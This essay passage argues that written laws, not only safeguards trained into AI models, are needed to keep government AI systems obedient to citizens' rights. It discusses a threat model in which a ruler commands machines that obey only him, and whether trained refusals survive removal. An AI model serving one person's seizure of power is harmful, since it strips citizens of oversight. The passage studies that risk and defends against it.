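Governments are already buying AI systems, which is one reason to work on those systems before written rights. Forethought points out that companies are writing the documents that set out how their models should behave, and that the defence and intelligence bills the US Congress has to pass every year could include rules for government AI. Once a ruler had an army of machines that obeyed only him, citizens might have no way to make him change them. A written right would not give citizens that power, and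 winning one could persuade a movement to disband too soon. Constitutions often fail anyway, and Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimate that half of democratic constitutions last no more than 16 years.

But 16 years is a long time compared with the life of an AI model. A safeguard trained into one model disappears when a government replaces that model, unless the developer has to build it into the next one. A law can require the safeguard in every future model. Rules are also much easier to write than machinery is to build, and legislators can sometimes adopt them quickly. The states ratified the Fifteenth Amendment within a year of Congress proposing it, and Congress relied on it 95 years later to pass the Voting Rights Act. By contrast, nobody has shown that an AI system's refusal to break the law would survive a determined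 government's attempt to remove it.

The Fifteenth Amendment, though, came back into use only when the citizens it protected regained leverage. If automation ended citizens' leverage for good, a written right might have force only if the government's machines obeyed it, and they would need a law precise enough to follow. A fixed election date or a cap on how many armed machines one person may command would leave the machines, and the citizens watching them, far less to interpret than a duty to "meet basic needs." Legislators could write such precise clauses now. Courts and opposition parties could then test whether government systems obeyed them while human officers could still refuse to deploy systems that failed.
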